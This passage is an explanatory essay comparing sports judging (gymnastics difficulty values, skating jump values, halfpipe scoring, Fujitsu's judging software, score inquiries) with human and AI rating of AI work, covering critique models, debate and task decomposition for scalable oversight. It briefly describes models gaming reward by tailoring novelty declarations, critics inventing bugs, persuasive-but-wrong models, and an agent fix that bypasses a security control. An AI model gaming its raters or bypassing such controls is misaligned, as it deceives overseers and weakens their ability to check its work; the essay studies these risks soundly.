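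Grading judges by consensus can also change who is on the panel. If a federation keeps selecting the judges who come closest to the median, it will lose some careless judges and some who regularly see what others miss. Agreement will rise either way, and no one can tell from the marks alone which kind of judge has left. The same could happen to a group of AI raters if a developer dismisses those who agree least with the rest.

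Developers can find perceptive raters by planting errors. In work OpenAI published in 2024, contractors inserted subtle bugs into computer programs, and researchers used these known bugs to test human and AI reviewers. A developer can likewise change one step in a long proof that a machine has already checked, even if the developer could not have written the proof. Raters who catch planted errors deserve more attention when they are the only ones to object, though planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make.

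Another method, from Dražen Prelec and colleagues in 2017, is to ask people for their own answer and what they think others will answer. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg often also know that most people will get it wrong, while those who choose Philadelphia expect others to agree with them. The correct answer is therefore more popular than people predicted, even though only a minority give it. In the researchers' tests, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer led to about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

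Asking raters to predict each other's verdicts could help evaluate AI work when a few raters understand a flaw and realize how easy it is to overlook. If 30 percent of raters call a proof invalid but raters predicted on average that only 10 percent would, the developer should recheck the proof. This method can't reveal a flaw that no rater has noticed.

### Is better work always easier to judge?

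The link between better performances and smaller errors has a simple explanation. Execution judges deduct for faults, and a better routine gives them fewer to miss. Suppose each fault costs 0.1 and a judge notices each one with a probability of one half. For *n* faults, the spread of the judge's deductions is

0.1 × √(n / 4)

In this model, the spread of judges' marks is 0.2 points for a routine with 16 faults and 0.1 for one with four. The square of the spread falls linearly with the number of faults. Heiniger and Mercier found nearly the same pattern in artistic gymnastics, except for the very best routines.

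The explanation holds only if a perfect performance is one without faults and judges already know what the faults are. In their study of eight sports, Heiniger and Mercier found that dressage did not fit the pattern. Its judges agreed most about average rides and disagreed more as scores approached perfection, at every level of competition in the data and from every judging position around the arena. Heiniger and Mercier think the simplest explanation is that the judges have different ideas of what makes a ride better than average.

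AI work beyond human ability may resemble dressage more than the vault. A better proof may use an unfamiliar method, and a better research plan may depend on a prediction that no rater can assess. Such work can give raters more to check, and they may mistake its best features for faults. The gymnastics pattern could still hold where the standard stays simple. For example, a program that always returns the right output remains easy to test, however ingenious it is.

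Raters may also agree about superhuman work just because the scale has a maximum. If the maximum is 10 and a panel's median mark is 9.9, at least half the marks are between 9.9 and 10. The raters may also have given full marks to two answers of very different quality.

The JEP formula would then penalize dissent most where a developer most needs to hear it. The program sets a minimum of 0.05 for the usual spread. At that minimum, a judge who deducts half a point for a real fault that everyone else missed has a scaled error of 10. If that judge matched the consensus exactly on 99 other routines, this one deduction would raise the judge's marking score from a perfect 0 to 1, the same as an average judge's.

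A developer can measure how rater error changes with quality instead of assuming that it shrinks. Raters could assess increasingly difficult proofs, some valid and some with planted errors, before a proof checker shows which are valid. If their error rate rises once the proofs are harder than any they could have written, close agreement among the others on the hardest work is no reason to dismiss the one rater who disagrees.

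## How do sports score a move nobody has done before?

Every method of checking judges compares their marks with what is usual. When an athlete invents a move, there is nothing to compare the mark with, because the rubric doesn't list the move and no judge has marked it before. Gymnastics sets a value for a new move shortly before the first attempt at a major event. Figure skating may set one years ahead, and snowboarding doesn't set one.

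### How a new element enters the Code

Before a competition, a gymnast's coach submits the new element to a technical committee, with a written description, drawings and normally a video. The committee compares the element with those already in the Code of Points and gives it a provisional value. The gymnast then has to perform the element successfully at an official international competition. If she does, it goes into the Code with its own symbol.

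A committee's decision about one gymnast's new element becomes a rule for every gymnast. FIG (2026) circulated a list of the elements that women added in 2025, including one that Yihan Zhang of China did on the uneven bars at a World Cup in Cottbus. It also promised an updated Code and fuller explanations in its Help Desk, a guide to applying the Code.

A new move can have a provisional value years before it is named for the gymnast who did it. In May 2021, Simone Biles of the United States became the first woman to do a Yurchenko double pike, a vault with two somersaults, in competition. Defector's *Women's Gymnastics Is Blasting Into The Future* reports that the committee provisionally valued it at 6.6, while the head of the U.S. women's program had expected 6.8. The vault was named for Biles only after she landed it at the 2023 World Championships.

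### The dispute over Biles's dismount

Biles had already clashed with the committee over a dismount from the balance beam. At the U.S. championships in August 2019, she performed a double-double, which is two backward somersaults with two twists. American officials gave it a provisional difficulty rating of I, worth 0.9 points. Before the World Championships that October, the women's technical committee lowered this to H, worth 0.8. AP's *Gymnastics body says risk affected Biles dismount grading* points out that H was still one letter higher than any other element on the women's beam.

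The complaint was about the size of the step. The same dismount with one twist was a G, so the second twist, which nobody had added in about 30 years, earned a tenth of a point. Balance Beam Situation's *Double-Twisting Double Tuck (Biles)* compares this with what the second twist earned elsewhere:

| Apparatus | One twist | Two twists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven bars | D (0.4) | F (0.6) | 0.2 |
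| Floor | E (0.5) | H (0.8) | 0.3 |
| Balance beam | G (0.7) | H (0.8) | 0.1 |

By that reasoning, the dismount should have been rated I or J. The committee replied that it also considers risk, safety and the direction of the sport. *Is Simone Biles' new beam dismount too risky for others?* (Katz, 2019) quotes the fullest version of its statement, in which the committee mentioned the danger of landing on the neck and said it had to protect gymnasts around the world, not judge one gymnast's case alone. AP reports that FIG sometimes lowers the value of a risky element to make safer ones more attractive.

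The effect on a gymnast's choice is easy to calculate. A fall costs 1.0, so if smaller faults are equally likely either way, the second twist is worth adding only when

increase in value > increase in the chance of a fall × 1.0

If the move is rated H, including it raises a gymnast's expected score as long as it makes a fall less than 10 percentage points more likely. If it is rated J, the limit is 30 percentage points. A gymnast who is only fairly sure of the move would therefore try it at J and leave it out at H.

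Biles objected that the federation kept asking for harder skills and then refused to credit them. "If you're going to give it an H, nobody's going to try it," she said. The committee may have wanted to keep other gymnasts from trying the dismount. Dominique Dawes, a 1996 Olympic champion, thought the precaution was pointless because no other gymnast could do it anyway.

The committee did not explain why the second twist should earn less on the beam than on the floor. It described the risk as present in double-somersault dismounts "with/without twists," which is a reason to lower the value of all of them, including the G. Biles also suspected that a gymnast from another country would have received a J. Little supports this, since the committee gave a J to her other new element that week, a triple-twisting double somersault on the floor.

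USA Gymnastics asked for a higher value, but the request went to the committee that had set the original one, and the committee left it unchanged. Vyas (2019) quotes the American federation's view that safety matters but that a skill should get "the value that it merits." USA Gymnastics was considering how hard the dismount was, while the committee was also considering how many gymnasts it wanted to attempt it. A single letter had to reflect both considerations. The public was confused too, and Bregman, in *Fact check*, had to correct a widely shared claim that FIG had banned the move. FIG could have published the difficulty as a J and listed a safety reduction of 0.2 separately. The score would have been the same, and everyone could have seen how much of it reflected difficulty and how much reflected safety.

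### A price for a jump that nobody had landed

The quadruple Axel had a price long before anyone could collect it. ISU's *Communication No. 2089* (2017) lists it at 15.0 points, the highest base value of any jump. An Axel takes off forward and so needs an extra half turn, which made it possible to extrapolate from easier jumps. The same list gives these values for the Axel and for the Lutz, the next hardest jump:

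| Rotations | Lutz | Axel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Double | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Triple | 6.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Quadruple | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |

The Axel's extra half turn added more points with each rotation up to the triple, then fewer at the quadruple. If it had still been worth 2.5 points, as it was at the triple, the quadruple Axel would have been worth 16.1. The ISU's value was therefore a judgment, like the committee's H, and did not follow from the values of easier jumps.

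The ISU lowered its values for quadruple jumps in 2018. When Ilia Malinin landed the first clean quadruple Axel in competition, at Lake Placid in September 2022, it earned a base value of 12.50, NBC Sports reported. Because the jump already had a value, the officials only had to decide whether he had completed the rotation and how well he had done the jump. In late November 2026 he was still the only skater to have done one, according to his ISU biography.

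In figure skating, a jump that isn't on the ISU's list of base values earns nothing. In early 2023 Malinin's coach, Rafael Arutunian, imagined him surprising everyone with a quintuple jump, but NBC Sports noted that it would have scored zero. The ISU then gave base values to five kinds of quintuple jump from the 2024–25 season, leaving out only the Axel. Nobody had landed one in competition by January 2026, according to *Olympics-Malinin eyes quintuple jump post-Milano Cortina Games* (Ewing, 2026). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the engineer Anette Hosoi says her rough calculations convinced her that five rotations are possible and that six probably are not. The list may therefore already cover most of the jumps a human can do.

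Skating can set a jump's value before anyone has landed it because each jump is defined by one of six takeoffs and a number of rotations, which makes a new one easy to describe. Gymnasts can combine grips, positions, twists and somersaults in too many ways for FIG to list in advance, so it values a new move only when somebody asks.

### Judging without a price list

In the snowboard halfpipe, judges mark a whole run from 0 to 100 on overall impression. They consider height, difficulty, variety and execution, and whether the rider is moving the sport forward. Tricks have no base values, so a rider can try a new one without telling anybody beforehand. Judges use the first runs to set the level for the day, leaving room at the top for something better, and place later runs above or below them. Street skateboarding judges score even single tricks this way. At the 2024 Olympics, Yuto Horigome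 of Japan received 97.08 for his last trick and won by a tenth of a point.

When judges mainly have to decide whether one performance beats another, their task is close to what raters do in RLHF. New tricks are easy to score this way, but the judges must recognize within seconds what they saw and how hard it was.

Scoring a new move can be very uncertain, as the halfpipe final at the 2022 Olympics showed. Ayumu Hirano of Japan landed a triple cork, a trick with three off-axis flips that was new to the Olympic halfpipe, in a run full of other hard tricks. The six judges' marks ranged from 89 to 96. His score of 91.75 put him behind Scotty James of Australia, and many commentators were outraged. Hirano did the same tricks again in his last run, scored 96.00 and won. He may have ridden better the second time, or the judges may have realized they had scored the first run too low. Nobody can tell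 which from the scores, because they rate each run only as a whole.

### What makes a new move judgeable

Biles's dismount was a new combination of familiar elements, two somersaults and two twists. The committee knew the move was coming, could watch it on video as often as it liked, and could compare it with a version that had one twist fewer. Halfpipe judges get no advance notice and no time to study a new trick, but a triple cork only adds one flip to the familiar double cork.

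When a technique breaks with the accepted idea of good form, judges can get it badly wrong. Ski jumpers used to hold their skis parallel, and judges took off style points if they didn't. In the late 1980s the Swedish jumper Jan Boklöv spread his skis into a V, which gave him more lift. Judges marked him down, but he flew so far that he won the 1988–89 World Cup title. Within a few years almost every leading jumper had copied him and judges had stopped deducting points for the V.

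The ski jumper Jan Boklöv won with his skis in a V because the judges controlled only part of his score and the rest came from the distance he jumped. If the judges had decided the whole score, the V might have looked like bad technique for much longer. Evaluators may likewise mistake an unfamiliar AI output for a bad one if they have no objective measure, like distance, to check their judgment against.

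### Mathematics has its own measuring tape

Mathematicians can often check a result without understanding how it was found. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if such a formula's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the formula, is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial formula can always undo the first. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician confirms that the determinant is a constant other than zero and that two different inputs give the same output, which means no formula can undo it. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by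 brute-force search.

A long proof has no such shortcut, but if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check whether every step follows from the ones before. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version completed a day after the proof.

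Formal checking also works on proofs that use unfamiliar constructions. When OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate hard problems, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof introduced a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A human referee might have needed months to trust such a construction, but Lean checks it by the same rules as a textbook exercise. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the original conjecture meant, which is far less work than checking the proof.

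A proof can be correct without anybody understanding it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual number. Like the coach's submission to a technical committee, the video requires people presenting something new to describe it in terms the reviewers know. The video is weak evidence that a theorem is true, because an author can explain a false proof fluently.

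### How people mark unfamiliar work

Most AI output cannot be checked by a formal proof or a measured distance, so raters' reactions to novelty matter more. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported an experiment in which 142 medical researchers each evaluated 15 randomly assigned research proposals. They gave highly novel proposals lower scores. The experiment could not show whether those scores were mistaken, because nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

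In 2017, Jian Wang and colleagues reported that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier work tended to appear in less prestigious journals and took longer to attract citations. In the long run, though, these papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent. Citations measure influence, not truth, but the pattern suggests that reviewers undervalue some unfamiliar work when they first see it.

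Studies that use solutions known to be correct are closer to the problem of rating AI. In 2011 Erhan Bingölbali reported that many primary school teachers in Turkey struggled to mark correct answers that pupils had reached by an unusual method. In the best-known case from AI, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the 37th move of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 in a place where experts would hardly ever play. A commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

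AI judges may have a similar weakness. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that language models gave higher marks than people did to text the models were likely to produce, even when the models had not written it. The finding concerns everyday chat answers, so it does not show that AI judges reject correct but surprising solutions to hard problems, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

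Raters can also be too generous, as they were with the AI research ideas that lost their lead once researchers carried them out. So a developer cannot fix the problem with a bonus for originality.

Time to study seems to help. In an experiment Lisa Schut and colleagues published in 2025, four chess grandmasters studied positions illustrating ideas that the program AlphaZero used but people rarely did. All four then found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions than before. The experiment had no control group, so general practice may explain part of the gain.

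### A new-element procedure for AI

An AI developer could adapt the gymnastics procedure for work that raters do not recognize, though its value for AI is untested.

Along with an unusual answer, the model would declare what is new, which parts rest on known methods, and which step a reviewer should check first. As in diving, work that didn't match the declaration would score zero. But a model trained on the results might learn to declare novelty whenever slower review gave higher scores, or to hide it whenever quick review did. The developer would therefore need a second way to spot novelty, such as looking for disagreement among several reward models, as the backflip experiment did. Answers that raters said they couldn't compare would also go to a reviewer with more time, instead of being discarded as they were in that experiment.

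Until that review, the answer would have only a provisional rating, perhaps a range, and the developer would not train on it. A hasty rating can do harm. Suppose a model's familiar method gives correct answers 60 percent of the time and a new method gives them 80 percent of the time. Raters reject every wrong answer and accept every correct one that uses the familiar method, but they accept only half of the correct answers that use the new one. The new method's answers are then accepted 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the familiar method, so training steers the model toward the worse method. Raters would have to accept more than 75 percent of the new method's correct answers before training would steer the model toward it.

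The dispute over Biles's dismount suggests recording two ratings, one for how good the work is and another for whether the developer wants more of it. An AI agent might fix a program in an ingenious way that also bypasses a security control. If raters mark the fix as incorrect because they disapprove of the bypass, the reward model learns to treat a working fix as a broken one. With separate ratings, the developer can discourage the bypass and still record that the fix works.

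With no precedent to use, reviewers in the slower review could break the work into steps they know, ask for a formal proof, or run an experiment. They would then add their conclusion to the rubric with an example, as FIG adds a new element to its Code, so that ordinary raters could handle the next case. FIG can do this by committee because women gymnasts introduce few new elements each year. A model in training may produce thousands of odd answers in a day, most of them wrong, so a developer could review only a sample. The sample should include some answers that raters confidently rejected, because any counterpart to Boklöv's V would be among them.

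## What do replays, sensors and AI assistants add?

A second look at a routine or an AI answer helps only if it gives the reviewer information that the first look did not. Sports judges get this information from slow-motion video, timing devices and, most recently, software that measures the positions of a gymnast's joints, while AI developers mostly get it from another AI model.

### Slow motion in skating

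Skating's technical panel uses replay for questions that are too quick for the eye, such as whether a skater completed a jump's rotation before landing. The answer can be worth more than any judge's grade. In recent seasons, a triple Axel has earned these base values:

| Missing rotation | Base value |
|---|---|
| Less than a quarter turn | 8.0 |
| Exactly a quarter turn | 8.0, but with lower grades from the judges |
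| More than a quarter but less than half a turn | 6.4 |
| Half a turn or more | 3.3 |

A difference of a few degrees around the half-turn line changes the base value by 3.1 points. The panel can slow the landing down on replay, but the footage usually comes from one camera, so the panel still sees the blade from only one side. The ISU's handbook tells the panel to consider the camera angle and to decide doubtful cases in the skater's favor.

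Slow motion is better suited to establishing facts than to judging how bad a fault was. In 2018 Jochim Spitz and colleagues showed 88 elite soccer referees clips of tackles at normal speed or in slow motion. The referees were about equally accurate at deciding whether a tackle was a foul, but they chose harsher punishments after watching in slow motion.

### Timing a trampolinist

Trampolining converts a measurement directly into points. A device records when the gymnast leaves the trampoline bed and when he touches it again, and each second in the air over the ten jumps of a routine adds one point. A gymnast who averages 1.8 seconds per jump earns 18 points, and one who averages 1.7 seconds earns 17. Ignoring air resistance and changes in body position, the height of a jump is

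height = g × time² / 8

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The first gymnast rises about 4.0 meters and the second about 3.5. A judge would struggle to see that difference consistently over ten jumps, but a timer has no trouble with it. Sensors also record how far from the center of the bed the gymnast lands. Judges still mark his form, because neither measurement shows whether he bent his knees.

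Measurements can also approximate a larger part of a score. *A Focused Narrative Review of Selected Evidence on Gymnastics Training Optimization* describes a study that ranked dives by measured height, angle and distance. The resulting ranking was close to the one from the competition, but this does not show which of the two was better.

### How gymnastics software measures an angle

Gymnastics has the most ambitious of these instruments, the Judging Support System (JSS). FIG, now called World Gymnastics, has worked on it with the Japanese technology company Fujitsu since 2017. Early versions used lasers, but the current one uses ordinary video from Fujitsu's synchronized cameras, four at most apparatus and eight at the floor exercise.

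According to World Gymnastics' *AI Description*, JSS works in two stages. A neural network trained on many examples first estimates the 3D positions of the gymnast's joints. A second program then identifies the element using rules that people programmed from the Code of Points. The second program does not learn from judges' marks, so it cannot pick up their habits the way a reward model can.

Once the software has the coordinates, finding an angle is simple geometry. In a leap, the split angle is the angle between the thighs. If *u* and *v* are the arrows from the hips to the two knees, then

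cos(split angle) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where *u · v* means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and |*u*| is the length of *u*. Suppose each knee is 40 centimeters from the hips horizontally and 5 centimeters below them. The split angle is then about 166 degrees. With both knees 2 centimeters higher, it is about 171 degrees. (The formula never gives more than 180 degrees, so a program must also check which way the legs bend to measure a split that goes past a straight line.)

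This calculation gives the same answer from any seat in the arena, which removes the viewing error that misled judges of the cross on rings. The coordinates can still be wrong, however. IEEE Spectrum's *Fujitsu Plans to Support Professional Judges With Lidar and AI* reported a target error of less than 1 centimeter for the early laser version. If both knees in the example were misplaced by 1 centimeter in the same vertical direction, the angle would change by almost 3 degrees. The measurement would still be useful, but an error of that size can change the result of a close call when the limit is 170 degrees.

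### When officials consult it

JSS makes no official decisions. *Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds* (2019) explains that at the 2019 World Championships, the superior jury, which oversees the judges, could consult JSS about difficulty for an inquiry or a blocked score. An inquiry is a challenge to a score by the gymnast's team, and a blocked score is one the scoring system holds back because officials disagree too much. JSS covered four apparatus at those championships, which were its first, and all ten by 2023.

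It has since moved closer to routine use. According to World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)*, supervisors tested it on two apparatus in 2025 and are due to use it on all ten at the 2026 World Championships in Rotterdam.

Government Technology's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Gymnastics Judging* describes the best-documented successes of JSS, which came at the 2023 championships. The Croatian gymnast Tin Srbić challenged his high bar score, and a review with JSS raised it by 0.2 points, enough for a silver medal. The Australian Clay Mason Stephens gained more than three points on the pommel horse because judges had missed some of his elements and then penalized him for a short routine. But score sheets did not record when officials had used JSS, and even senior officials could not say how often they had.

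### How accurate is it?

A Fujitsu spokesman told the magazine that JSS could recognize about 2,000 elements and was about 90 percent accurate, compared with a person identifying the same element. That figure measures agreement with people, who also make mistakes. A men's routine has eight counting elements. If the system had a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent of the time. The true figure may be much higher because real routines contain many easy elements, but the calculation shows why officials might use such a system for reviews before letting it set scores.

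In *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam*, Ishikawa, Yasu and colleagues (2026) compared JSS with judges on a leap that judges often dispute. In a switch leap to ring position, the gymnast splits her legs in the air, arches her back and brings her rear foot up to her head. If judges don't accept the ring, the leap drops from an E to a C and loses 0.2 points. Four college gymnasts performed 110 of these leaps, and a coach picked out 46 borderline ones. Five certified judges then saw each borderline leap once, at normal speed.

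In the study, JSS accepted 24 of the 46 leaps and a majority of the judges accepted 17. The two verdicts matched on 35 leaps, or 76 percent. In nine of the 11 disagreements, JSS accepted a leap that the majority rejected. All five judges agreed with one another on only 18 leaps. The researchers had chosen hard cases, so agreement would be higher on ordinary ones.

Nobody independently established which leaps deserved credit, so the study cannot show whether JSS or the judges were more accurate. The rule requires the rear foot to reach at least the top of the head, but JSS accepted three leaps in which its own measurements put the toe 1 to 4 centimeters too low. Every judge rejected all three. Fujitsu may have built in a tolerance, but its exact decision rules are secret. JSS rejected another leap with the toe 3 centimeters too low, but every judge accepted it. That leap had a very wide split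 and a high rear knee, and Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that judges respond to the overall shape.

### A new instrument can change the standard

After the Rotterdam championships, the coach Rick McCharles complained that JSS could not analyze curved body lines. In *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), he also says he and others assumed the system had made officials stricter about straight and piked body positions, so that some gymnasts lost credit for skills judges had accepted weeks earlier. He supports the project but called this unfair. McCharles reports in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) that Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert, sent the federation a list of concerns about how officials had used the system.

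McCharles's explanation is only an assumption, and testing it would require comparing decisions on similar skills before and after the change. Even if the stricter calls were correct under the Code, gymnasts had trained for the way judges used to apply it. An AI developer who gives raters a better tool may likewise see a model's scores fall even though the model has not changed. Having raters rescore some old answers with the new tool would show how much of the fall came from the tool.

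### Computer vision in skating

In skating, computer vision is more established in training and broadcasting than in judging. Jerry Lu, formerly of the MIT Sports Lab, built OOFSkate, which measures a jump from a video and estimates the grade of execution an international panel would give it. Anette Hosoi, who helps run the lab, told MIT News that software using one camera measures movement across the picture well but depth poorly. Poor depth measurement matters little for a jump's height, number of rotations or landing quality, so the method suits jumps well.

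Whether AI can judge artistry is still a research question. Hosoi and her colleagues are using skating scores to study whether AI models reach aesthetic judgments through anything like human reasoning or only repeat what people tend to say. A model could predict component marks accurately in either case, much as Rai and Kovashka's program predicted grades while often attending to the wrong part of the video.

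The ISU leaves both the technical calls and the grades to people. Its new head of officials, Emilie Billow, discussed the role of technology in an October interview (Kellar, 2026, *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*). Jump rotation would be the most natural place to start automating, because the rules already specify a quantity for it. They specify no comparable quantity for composition or presentation.

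### What an athlete can challenge

Gymnasts may challenge their difficulty score but not their execution score. This makes sense if challenges are meant to correct factual errors, since a video can show that judges missed an element but cannot settle whether a landing looked controlled.

Challenging a score also carries a risk. European Gymnastics' *Inquiry Form* requires the coach to state the expected difficulty score, and the superior jury may raise, keep or lower the original. If the score does not go up, the national federation pays €300 for a first inquiry, €500 for a second and €1,000 for each later one. The fees discourage hopeless challenges, though they matter less to a rich federation. Gymnasts have no reason to report that their own score is too high, and they can't challenge a rival's, so inquiries mostly correct scores that are too low.

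The most famous inquiry ended up in court over its timing. In the floor final at the 2024 Paris Olympics, Jordan Chiles of the United States initially placed fifth with 13.666. Her coach challenged the value of a leap, and the jury raised the score to 13.766. That gave Chiles the bronze medal ahead of Ana Bărbosu of Romania, who had 13.700.

Chiles had performed last, so her coach had one minute to make the inquiry. Romania appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which found that the coach had been four seconds late and restored the original score. The International Olympic Committee gave the medal to Bărbosu. USA Gymnastics then presented video that it said showed the coach asking for the inquiry after 47 seconds, but CAS declined to reopen the case. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court sent the case back to CAS to reconsider in light of the recording, without deciding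 who should have the medal.

None of this litigation was about whether Chiles had done the leap. CAS also rejected a claim by another Romanian, Sabrina Maneca-Voinea, who lost 0.1 points for stepping out of bounds although replays suggested she had stayed in. Sports tribunals generally leave officials' decisions about a performance alone unless the officials acted in bad faith. A right of appeal therefore needs reliable records of procedure as well as good video. The European form now has spaces for the times of the spoken and written inquiries.

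Skaters have no right to contest their marks. In October, Leena Laaksonen, who chairs the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, said some people had suggested such a right in internal discussions. Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) quotes her as saying the ISU needed to consult more widely and work out how it could be done. A right to contest rotation calls would resemble the gymnastics system. A right to contest component marks would be harder to design, because a review panel could offer only another opinion.

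### Models that write critiques

The simplest AI counterpart to a replay is a critique, a list of possible faults that a model writes for the rater to check. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who did not. The researchers also found signs that models could sometimes detect a flawed answer without describing the flaw, which limits what a critique can reveal.

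A later OpenAI experiment, published in 2024 by Nat McAleese and colleagues, tested AI critics on computer code with planted bugs. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the critics reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

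False objections matter because most answers may be sound. Suppose 10 percent of answers contain a serious flaw, and a critic objects to 80 percent of the flawed answers and 30 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it objects to 80 flawed ones and 270 sound ones, so only 23 percent of its objections are justified. A rater who believed every objection would reject more than three sound answers for each flawed one.

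One remedy is to check the critic's criticisms. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a mathematics model whose training used one AI system to look for faults in proofs and another to check whether those faults were real. Adding the second system raised the average quality score of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof grades less accurate. The second system also supplied those scores, so they are weak evidence of what a mathematician would think of the critiques. The finished model's gold-medal-level results on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are stronger evidence.

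### Debate before a judge

A single critic may be wrong in a way the rater cannot detect. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Each system would have a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge would need to follow only the point on which they finally disagreed. In a small test, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two debaters, one honest and one not, chose them.

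Early tests with people were less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written debates did not help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. Later experiments used longer debates and better debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that judges who could not read the story chose the correct answer from two options 88 percent of the time after a debate between AI models, compared with 60 percent without one. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so judges did not have to rely entirely on the debaters' honesty.

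Debate helps most when the debaters know something that the judge does not. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information but lacked skill. A rater facing work beyond their ability often lacks skill rather than information.

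More recent results are similarly mixed. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. People were 10 percent more accurate when two AI advisers debated than when a single adviser helped them. Debate helped people with mainstream views more than skeptics, whose starting beliefs were more often wrong. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) modeled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. At a skill gap where the stronger player would normally win about 91 percent of games, the overseer succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate but no more than about 14 percent in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code.

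Debate also faces a theoretical objection. A dishonest debater can present an argument with hundreds of plausible steps, knowing that one of them must be wrong but that nobody can find it. The honest debater can only say that an error exists somewhere, which is also what a dishonest debater would say about a sound argument. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that provably avoids this problem if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probability of each step. It is not yet known whether real arguments about difficult research meet that condition.

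### Breaking a task into parts

Developers can also divide a task into parts small enough for raters to judge. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarize short passages of a book, then summarize those summaries, and so on until it had one for the whole book. Raters could check each summary against the text it was based on without reading the whole book. Most of the final summaries were well below the level of an average human summary. People who had read the books rated about 5 percent of them 6 out of 7, roughly that level, and another 15 percent 5 out of 7. Even when each step is faithful to the text it summarizes, the final summary can fail to convey a novel's plot, because a detail in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30.

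Mathematical solutions are easier to divide into parts that can be judged separately. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of AI solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose among many attempted solutions to competition problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on final answers. These problems are now too easy for current models, but the experiment shows that judgments of parts can give better guidance than a verdict on the whole, even when that verdict is correct.

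### Measurements and arguments

A timer under a trampoline measures something the rules already define as valuable, and it gains nothing if a particular gymnast wins. People choose what such instruments measure, and Fujitsu has a commercial interest in JSS, but the instruments do not adjust their readings to persuade a judge. An AI critic or debater, by contrast, gives the rater an argument. Like the models Wen and colleagues trained, it may have learned to be persuasive when it is wrong, and it may share the errors of the model it is criticizing, as AI judges do.

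Developers partly control the difference, because an assistant can supply evidence instead of a verdict. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people different kinds of AI help with fact-checking. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its own conclusion, explanation and confidence, but were better at deciding when to trust it if it showed only search results and relevant evidence.

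The best evidence that a computer program has a bug is often an input that makes it fail. The rater can run the program on that input and see the failure without trusting the critic or understanding how it found the bug. Software can similarly check a quotation against its source, though a debater can still choose a misleading quotation. The rater has no similar way to check an objection that a research plan is unlikely to succeed.

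## Where does the comparison break down?

If the three scores that count for a dive are all 8s and the judges applied the rules honestly, the dive was worth the points the formula gives. But every rater can approve an AI's answer about a drug dose in good faith and in line with the rubric, and the dose can still be dangerous.

### No panel can vote a wrong answer right

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures by whether a right result exists independently of them. Gambling has no such result, since any outcome of fair bets is fair. A criminal trial does have one, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

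Sports judging is partly like each of these. Whether a gymnast bent her knees is a fact, and a judge can get it wrong. But only the Code of Points determines the correct deduction for bent knees, and FIG could have chosen other numbers. Sport may also let a factual mistake stand to keep a result settled, as when Sabrina Maneca-Voinea's score in Paris kept a mistaken deduction for stepping out of bounds.

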